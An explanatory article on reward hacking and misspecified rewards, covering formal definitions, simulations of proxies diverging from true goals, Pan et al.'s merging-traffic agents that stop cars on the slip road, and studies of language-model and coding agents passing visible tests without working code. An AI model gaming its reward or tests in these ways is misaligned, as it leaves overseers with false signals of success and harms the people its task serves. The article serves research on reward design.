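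The mathematician Terence Tao has compared Goodhart's law to the fact that the location of a function's maximum can be very unstable. Two functions may agree closely in typical cases and still have their highest points far apart, because they differ in a few unusual cases. It is therefore risky to judge how a proxy will behave at its maximum from how well it matches the goal on average.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large the effect can be. A program recommends content to a user over 100 rounds and adjusts its recommendations according to the user's answers. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the program has shown. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the same formula for the goal and the measure, but in the measure they assumed that the user's taste drifts more slowly than it does. They tried 100,000 values for the size of the program's adjustments.

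The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but different adjustment sizes maximised them. An adjustment size of 0.31 gave the highest goal score, 56,539. The highest score on the measure, 61,099, came from an adjustment size of 0.19, which scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2 per cent of the maximum.

The formula probably explains much of the drop. A perfect match between content and taste in a single round scores 100,000 points, more than either winning total, so a few near-perfect matches can decide which setting scores highest. A setting that produces those matches under one assumption about drift can easily miss them under another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

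An error in a single state can have a similar effect on a reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with a final goal that gives a large reward M and an intermediate goal that should give none. The proxy reward is correct in every state except the intermediate goal, where it is M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can receive any more reward.

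Suppose the reward M for reaching the final goal is 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps. Repeatedly returning to the final goal then earns an average of 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5 per step, so the agent with the highest proxy reward never reaches the final goal.

### What the reward leaves out

A designer may also leave something out of the reward altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when this does harm. In their model, a list of attributes describes the state of the world, and they make these assumptions:

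- People value every attribute and always want more of it.
- Every attribute uses resources, and the total is limited.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

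Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a program that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose none of the four can fall below 0, and the program starts with high diversity and well-being.

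| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the program reduces diversity and well-being a little and raises revenue and engagement a lot, so the true value rises. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true value. In the last step, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while diversity and well-being fall by a combined 2.

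The lower the omitted attributes can go, the worse the final state can be. In Neth's example, where the limit was 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and beauty (y) could not fall below 0, maximising happiness (x) gave a total of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the total would drop to about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this. It applies when moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The theorem holds for every incomplete proxy that meets the assumptions and every optimisation method.

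The theorem would not apply to Neth's example if the limit were x + y ≤ 10, because some states would then be both extreme and acceptable. The optimiser could always trade one unit of beauty for one unit of happiness, so beauty could fall for ever while the total stayed at 10. The trade becomes harmful only if each extra unit of happiness is worth less, or requires giving up more beauty, than the one before.

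The resources also have to be shared. If happiness and beauty had separate budgets, neglecting beauty would not free any resources for happiness. The model also leaves out side benefits. A robot rewarded for vacuuming the floor may also make the air cleaner, even though the reward doesn't include air quality. To assess whether an omission is dangerous, a designer can therefore ask what the omitted thing competes with for resources.

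### When is every improvement safe?

Even without shared resources, a change in behaviour might raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues used this possibility to give the first formal definition of reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

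J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Raising one can never lower the other, though it may leave it unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Any rise in the proxy is then at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen can lower the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward can't fall when the proxy rises.

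The two rewards become hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, with 1 against 0.9, but lower on the true reward, with 1 against 1.9.

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, this holds across all stochastic policies only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

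The reason is that expected return is linear. It equals the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits discounted), and added up. In the house, this is simply

J = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃

where each r is the reward for a room and each p is the probability of cleaning it. A policy is then a point in a cube with coordinates p₁, p₂ and p₃. Start from the middle of the cube, where the robot cleans each room half the time. Raise the attic's probability by 0.1 and lower the kitchen's by 0.2. The proxy rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1.

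The same kind of step, which raises one reward and lowers the other, exists whenever the weights in the two rewards are in different proportions. The robot can always take a small enough step of this kind from a point inside the cube. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, because those policies still fill a region in which the robot can take such a step. The same is true of policies that are nearly deterministic.

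In a finite set of policies, a small change to one policy may not produce another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some other reward function is unhackable with the first and neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They did this by changing the weights gradually until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. In the house, the designer could start with a weight of 1 on every room and lower the weight on the kitchen. At 0, the robot would earn the same whether it cleaned the kitchen or left it dirty, and below 0 it would earn more by leaving it dirty.

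Even when an unhackable proxy exists, it can be hard to recognise. Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy reward is 1 for each room it cleans, but the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot's choices involve no chance. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the kitchen is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms but earns a lower proxy reward. The designer therefore needs to know roughly what the kitchen is worth, which a simple proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

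A guarantee can also cover too few policies to be of much use in predicting what happens during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the one that is best under the proxy and a reference policy. This rules out a harmful switch between those two, but not between the many others that training may pass through.

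### A harmful trade may never happen

A pair of rewards is hackable if any harmful trade exists, even one that training may never find, and the definition counts a loss of one millionth the same as a disaster. It also treats the two rewards alike, so a policy with a low proxy and a very high true reward is enough to make them hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. If a policy that did so existed, the dishwashing reward would be hackable, but the agent would not be dangerous because of it. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later definitions account for how likely training is to reach each policy and how much true reward is at stake.

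The proxy that ignores the kitchen is hackable if the robot's choices can be random, but optimising it fully makes the robot clean the attic and bedroom every time. The true reward is then at least 2, compared with 1.5 for a robot that cleans each room half the time. A robot that already cleaned all three rooms would neither gain nor lose proxy reward if it stopped cleaning the kitchen.

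## How often does this happen, and do stronger optimisers make it worse?

A proof that a reward is hackable doesn't show how often proxies do damage in practice. Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure this by generating thousands of small tasks with random rewards. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained weaker and stronger agents on nine faulty rewards of the kind people might write.

### Thirty thousand data points

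The random tasks came in four types:

- square grids of up to 14 by 14 squares
- similar grids with a cliff along the bottom, where each move beside the edge had a 50 per cent chance of ending in a fall
- tasks with up to 512 states, in which random probabilities determined where each action led
- branching trees, in which half the branches ended the task and half led back to the root

For each task, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁. They treated R₀ as the true reward and made ten proxies by blending the two:

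proxy = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁

If a square is worth 0.8 under R₀ and −0.4 under R₁, it is worth 0.5 under the proxy with t = 0.25. The proxy is the true reward at t = 0 and is usually unrelated to the true reward at t = 1.

They varied optimisation pressure by controlling how random the policy stayed. One method adds a bonus for randomness to the proxy and finds the best policy for the sum. The other works out how much proxy reward each action could lead to and makes the higher-reward actions more likely, without ruling out the others. Both methods range from a policy that acts at random, under no pressure, to the best possible policy for the proxy, under full pressure. The researchers calculated each policy directly, so the results show the effects of maximising a proxy without the accidents of trial-and-error learning.

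The measure of damage is the normalised drop height. The true reward J₀ is first rescaled so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Then, with λ for the optimisation pressure,

drop height = (highest J₀ at any λ) − (J₀ at λ = 1)

If the true reward climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.7, the drop height is 0.1.

The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, a total that appears to count each proxy twice, once for each way of varying the optimisation pressure. Any drop above zero counted, and small drops were far more common than large ones. In follow-up tests on random tasks, the average drop was typically around 1 to 3 per cent of the possible range, including runs with no drop. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops, and the true reward peaked earlier. Short-sighted agents, with a low discount factor, caused slightly smaller drops. The number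 of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often rewards written by people fail. Blends with high t are nearly unrelated random rewards, which nobody would choose as proxies, and designers usually test a reward and fix it. But people also tend to leave out whole considerations, which a random blend doesn't imitate. The figure also misses some failures. A proxy that raises the true reward to 0.4 and leaves it there has a drop height of zero, although the agent has missed most of what it could have achieved.

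### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. As in the cube of cleaning policies, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. In general these points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

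With two states and two actions, the shape is flat and has at most four corners. Suppose a robot spends half its time in the kitchen and half in the nursery, whatever it does, and in each room it either vacuums or waits. Draw a square in which p, the chance that it vacuums in the kitchen, runs from left to right, and q, the chance that it vacuums in the nursery, runs from bottom to top. Vacuuming is worth 3 in the kitchen but −1 in the nursery, because it wakes the baby. The designer forgets the baby and rewards the amount of dirt removed, which gives 3 in the kitchen and 1 in the nursery. Apart from a constant factor,

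true reward = 3p − q

proxy = 3p + q

The proxy's arrow points right and slightly up, and the true reward's arrow points right and slightly down, about 37 degrees away. Training starts in the centre of the square and first moves along the proxy's arrow, because that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward rises too, since the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches the right-hand edge, the robot already vacuums the kitchen every time, so it can gain more proxy reward only by moving up the edge, which means vacuuming the nursery more often.

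| Point on the path | p | q | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Right-hand edge | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The best policy for the true reward is in the bottom right corner and is worth 3. The worst is worth −1, so the normalised drop height is 0.33 ÷ 4, or about 0.08.

Blending can change the outcome abruptly. If the proxy's weight on the nursery rises gradually from −1 to 1, full optimisation ends in the bottom right corner as long as the weight is negative. The optimum jumps to the top right corner as soon as the weight passes zero, when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 18 degrees. In the two-state example of Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward likewise rose and then fell under the more distant of two proxies.

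The 18 degrees is also the angle between the final proxy's arrow and a line pointing straight out through the right-hand edge. The true reward can fall along an edge only if its arrow makes a larger angle with the proxy's arrow than the outward line does. A task with more states has many more sides, and the path may run into one after another. Each time, the outward line tends to lie closer to the proxy's arrow, so the risk of a fall in true reward grows as optimisation continues. This holds exactly for a path that always takes the steepest way up, which real training methods follow only roughly.

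### Stopping before the turn

The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. The designer doesn't know the direction of the true reward, but may be willing to assume that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Suppose the outward line through an edge is at an angle φ from the proxy's arrow. Moving along that edge raises the proxy at sin φ times the rate it would have with nothing in the way. If φ is smaller than θ, at least one of the possible true rewards falls along the edge. The rule is therefore to stop when

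rise in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (the proxy's unobstructed rate)

In the nursery example, the unobstructed rate is √10, or about 3.16, and sin θ is 0.6, so the limit is about 1.9. Along the right-hand edge the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance, which is below the limit, so the rule stops training at the edge, with a true reward of 2.33 instead of 2.

The rule would also stop there if the designer had no baby and valued a clean nursery at 3. That true reward is about 27 degrees from the proxy, which is within the assumed limit. Stopping at the edge would give 5, while carrying on would give 6. The designer gives up the extra reward because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, even though many of them would have kept rising.

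When Karwowski and colleagues applied the early-stopping rule to their random tasks, it prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent and was highest in the cliff grids. In the tasks with random transitions, the typical loss was close to zero, but a minority of runs with large losses raised the average. Among the runs where a drop would have occurred, a fitted line suggests that stopping early avoided a net loss only when the drop was more than about 0.21, though individual runs varied widely around the line. Most drops were probably much smaller. The rule makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

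The method also needs a value for the angle θ, and its guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. A designer who can occasionally check the true reward, for example by asking experts, can estimate the angle, but measuring how often a policy takes each action in each state takes a lot of work and is imprecise in a large task.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, chose their proxies instead of drawing them at random. They used a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, a simulator of blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They divided the faults in their nine proxies into three kinds. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong importance. An ontological error uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as high speed instead of short journeys. A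 scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

The policies were neural networks, and the main test of the effect of capability was to make them 100 to 10,000 times larger.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
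| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | No penalty for political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
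| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. One of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with three of the four with ontological errors, but nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error. Pan and colleagues built every proxy to be faulty, so their results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

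In the clearest traffic case, cars join a highway from a slip road. The program controls a few of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but the people on the slip road were stuck there.

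For example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and cover 2 kilometres in 100 seconds. If it doesn't merge, the other 20 travel at 22 metres per second, and the average speed, including the stationary car, rises to about 21. The cars on the highway now take 91 seconds, but if the last car waits an hour, the average journey for all 21 takes more than four minutes.

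Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. When they trained the Riverraid agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The table lists the proxy in that test, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward. Letting the traffic program control acceleration more finely left the proxy roughly constant but lowered the true reward. When they increased random testing in the pandemic simulation, which gave the program more information about infections, the proxy showed no clear change and the true reward fell slightly.

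Greater capability helped in Riverraid when the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting. Pan and colleagues used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but the proxy worked well enough for most agents.

A sudden change is a particular problem for a designer who tests a reward on a small network first. In the merging task, the designer would have seen cars joining the highway properly, with no sign of what a larger network would do.

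### Who decides what the true reward is?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained new agents on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. They compared each agent with a reasonable baseline policy, such as a model of human driving, and counted it as reward hacking if the agent earned less true reward than the baseline. Higher numbers are better in this table, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

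| Setting | Baseline policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The damage was large in all three, but the simulators were already known to produce it, so the result confirms the earlier failures without showing how common they are. It also shows that a proxy can look good before it is optimised, since higher average speeds did go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite correlation in the merging task, but they measured it on their own agents' behaviour.

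The proxies were also less subtle than their descriptions suggest. In the pandemic test, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10 and two minor terms weights of 0.1 and 0.01 (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*). The true reward has the same terms plus political cost, also with a weight of 10, so the designer has forgotten a term weighted as heavily as infections.

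The two studies define the true reward differently in the glucose simulator. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who can't afford much insulin, so they made cost the true objective and health risk the proxy. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true objective and cost the proxy, so a policy that spends heavily to keep a patient safe meets their objective but fails the one Pan and colleagues used.

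The same difficulty affects attempts to count hacking directly. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) asked three experts to label 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other tasks. The experts found hacking in 21.3 per cent of all episodes, 28.7 per cent of those from Atari games and 16.2 per cent of those from robot simulations. But the robots' true objective was energy efficiency, so an agent that walked wastefully could count as hacking. Three of the 15 environments were built to provoke hacking, and the experts rated less than 4 per cent of the cases as critical. The 21.3 per cent figure is close to the 19.3 per cent figure only by coincidence, since the first counts episodes and the second counts proxies whose true reward fell at all.

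### Larger models, more hacking or less?

Recent experiments with language models give mixed results on whether stronger optimisers make the problem worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like the ones in the traffic simulator, with visible hacking appearing only once a model was large enough. The hacking rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. Models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families had similar rates.

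*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. It found that hacking was less common in larger models and with an improved reward. The lowest rate, 11.9 per cent, was for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with the improved reward.

*SpecBench* (2026) also found less hacking in stronger models. Coding agents wrote software that had to pass visible tests, and the researchers then ran hidden tests to check whether the software did what the user needed. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests because they had written code that fitted the individual checks without building a working system. The gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for stronger models, but none closed it completely.

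Greater capability can therefore reduce hacking when the intended solution is harder than the shortcut. A weak coding agent can satisfy a visible test with a shortcut long before it can build the whole program. In the merging task, small networks could already do what the designers intended, and larger ones found an unintended behaviour that scored higher. A designer who knows only that a model is stronger can't tell which of these situations applies.

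Comparisons between models also confound size with training, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about scale from them. It cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The two models are the same size, so the extra optimisation is a more likely cause than scale, although one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

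There is also evidence that many flawed rewards work well enough. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied language models trained with unreliable checks on their answers. The results fitted an earlier prediction that errors mainly slow learning down, provided the checks remain informative. Suppose a checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the best policy is still to answer correctly. But with a checker that passes every answer containing a certain phrase, a wrong answer with that phrase earns 1. More training can then lead the model to rely on the phrase instead of answering correctly, even if this checker makes fewer mistakes than the first on ordinary answers.

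*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical version of both views. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. A designer can't use the result to find the limit for a particular reward, and there was no warning sign before the merging cars crossed it.

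## How do people write reward functions, and where do they go wrong?

Pan and colleagues made their nine rewards faulty on purpose, but designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error. They pick some terms, guess a weight for each, train an agent and watch what it does. If the agent behaves oddly, they change a weight or add a term, then train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

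Suppose a robot earns 1 point for carrying a cup across a room and loses 5 if it spills the cup instead. Early in training it spills nearly every time, so it learns to stand still. The designer cuts the penalty to 0.5, and the robot starts moving. Carrying the cup used to score better than standing still only if the robot spilled it less than one time in six, but now it does even if the robot spills it three times in five. The designer minds spills as much as before, so the new penalty no longer reflects what the designer wants. It was chosen to suit one training method, and a method that learned to hold the cup steady sooner might have worked with the old penalty.

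### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 in the two states without hunger and 0 in the other two matches the objective exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from this reward function.

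Almost everyone (97 per cent) added other rewards or penalties anyway. Booth and colleagues then calculated the policy that maximised each submitted reward function and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as any policy could. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. Only 14 passed in every layout, so 53 per cent of the experts had failed to specify the task correctly.

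One participant's reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. Without discounting, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 per step and never eats. An agent that goes to the food gets 0.5 per step on the way there, 1 per step for the ten or so steps before thirst returns, and −0.05 per step on the way back.

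| Distance between food and water | Successful trip to the food | Same number of steps at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 11.35 points in 16 steps | 8 points |
| 9 steps | 14.05 points in 28 steps | 14 points |

At the longer distance, a successful trip gains only 0.05 points, and the agent becomes thirsty before reaching the food about 61 per cent of the time. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and go hungry.

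Most participants (83 per cent) had chosen their numbers by asking how good each state was. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so this method gives it a higher number. But an agent adds up its rewards over time, and only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned this.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave simpler tasks to people without AI expertise. Participants watched a video, for example of a robot moving a suitcase, and wrote a reward that would produce the same behaviour. About 47 per cent of the rewards were correct in the main study and 67 per cent in two later versions. The experts' success rate was also 47 per cent, but their tasks were harder because agents could get stuck in loops. When the participants listed goals instead, their most common mistake was to include a condition that was true partway through but not at the end, such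 as holding the suitcase.

### A reward that suits one algorithm

A designer who adjusts a reward until one agent learns well may be fitting the reward to that agent's hyperparameters, the settings that control training. These include the discount factor and the learning rate, which determines how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, meaning the rankings agreed on only about 54 per cent of pairs. Changing the learning rate gave 0.11.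 Most of these rewards were combinations of numbers that no person had chosen, so some of the disagreement may be noise among bad rewards.

The result was similar for 107 rewards that the experts had written during the study. Booth and colleagues trained agents on them with four algorithms and compared each pair of algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs and 0.25 for the sixth. For the reward with the largest gap between algorithms, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers ran that reward 30 more times, and the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so part of the original gap was luck, but a large difference remained. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the one that simply stated the true objective.

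The experts often abandoned rewards that worked better than the ones they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier written one that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's earlier reward gave 138,092 steps without hunger, and the final one gave 1,031. Chance may explain some of the 15 cases, because an earlier reward needed only four extra steps per 200-step episode to count as better, and each final reward was compared with several others under three algorithms.

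Whether it is a mistake to fit a reward function to one learning algorithm depends on what the reward is for. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, defines the best reward as the one that leads a given learning algorithm to the behaviour the designer asked for. By that definition, a reward can be ideal for one algorithm even if it works with no other. This becomes a problem when someone changes the algorithm or uses the reward to compare two algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help the agent learn.

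### Eight checks on self-driving cars

Published reward functions have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive simulated cars. They studied ten in detail and had to ask the papers' authors for missing information about nine of them. They also devised eight checks for reward functions that don't require an extra training run. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

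| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage driving habits instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly rewarded habits; of the eight examined in detail, none discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept only as much risk as people would? | 0 of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
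| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No disasters, but one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the problem fully? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

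Shaping rewards in the eight papers encouraged habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking other cars and not changing lanes. Each habit usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the papers separated its shaping rewards from the true reward.

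Crashing scores higher than staying parked because these rewards weight progress much more heavily than safety. One reward gave a point for every metre travelled. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would earn 501 points, while a parked car would earn 0. One of the seven rewards that failed this check was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

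### When does driving beat staying parked?

Under two of the reward functions, parking scored higher than a crash that was sure to happen, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash would have to be before parking scored higher than driving. Isele and colleagues published one of the two in 2018, for crossing an intersection. It gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit.

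| Outcome | Cost of time | Other reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| The car crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| The car stays parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Let p be the chance of crossing safely. Driving and parking are worth the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5 per cent of its trips, or about one in six. That is roughly five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so including the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car travels about 0.11 kilometres per collision.

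The stricter of the two rewards allows a collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash, which implies that those drivers travel about 2,000 kilometres per collision. The intersection reward allows crashes about 18,000 times as often as those drivers crash. Knox and colleagues also estimate that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age would travel about 75,000 kilometres per collision.

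The exact figure depends on the assumptions. If parking carried no penalty, the limit would be one crash in 14 trips instead of one in six. But no reasonable assumption closes a gap this large. With the other numbers unchanged, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 just to match the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

A designer might have a good reason for choosing 10, because an untrained policy that loses 180,000 points in every crash may learn never to move, as with the robot and the cup. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers also used these rewards to train cars in simulators, where a low penalty hurts nobody. The danger is that someone later treats the same formula as a definition of good driving.

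### Testing a reward before training

Knox and colleagues' second check compares a reward function with human judgement on a single pair of trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to many pairs with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau between that ranking and the ranking given by the reward function. Earlier measures either needed a known correct reward for comparison or gave only a yes-or-no answer.

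In their driving example, the reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The three outcomes and the risky car make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as the person does. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. It counts every disagreement equally, however dangerous. If the person had ranked 20 kinds of trip and this were still the only disagreement out of 190 pairs, the coefficient would be 0.99, although a car that crashes on one trip in ten would still earn more than a parked one.

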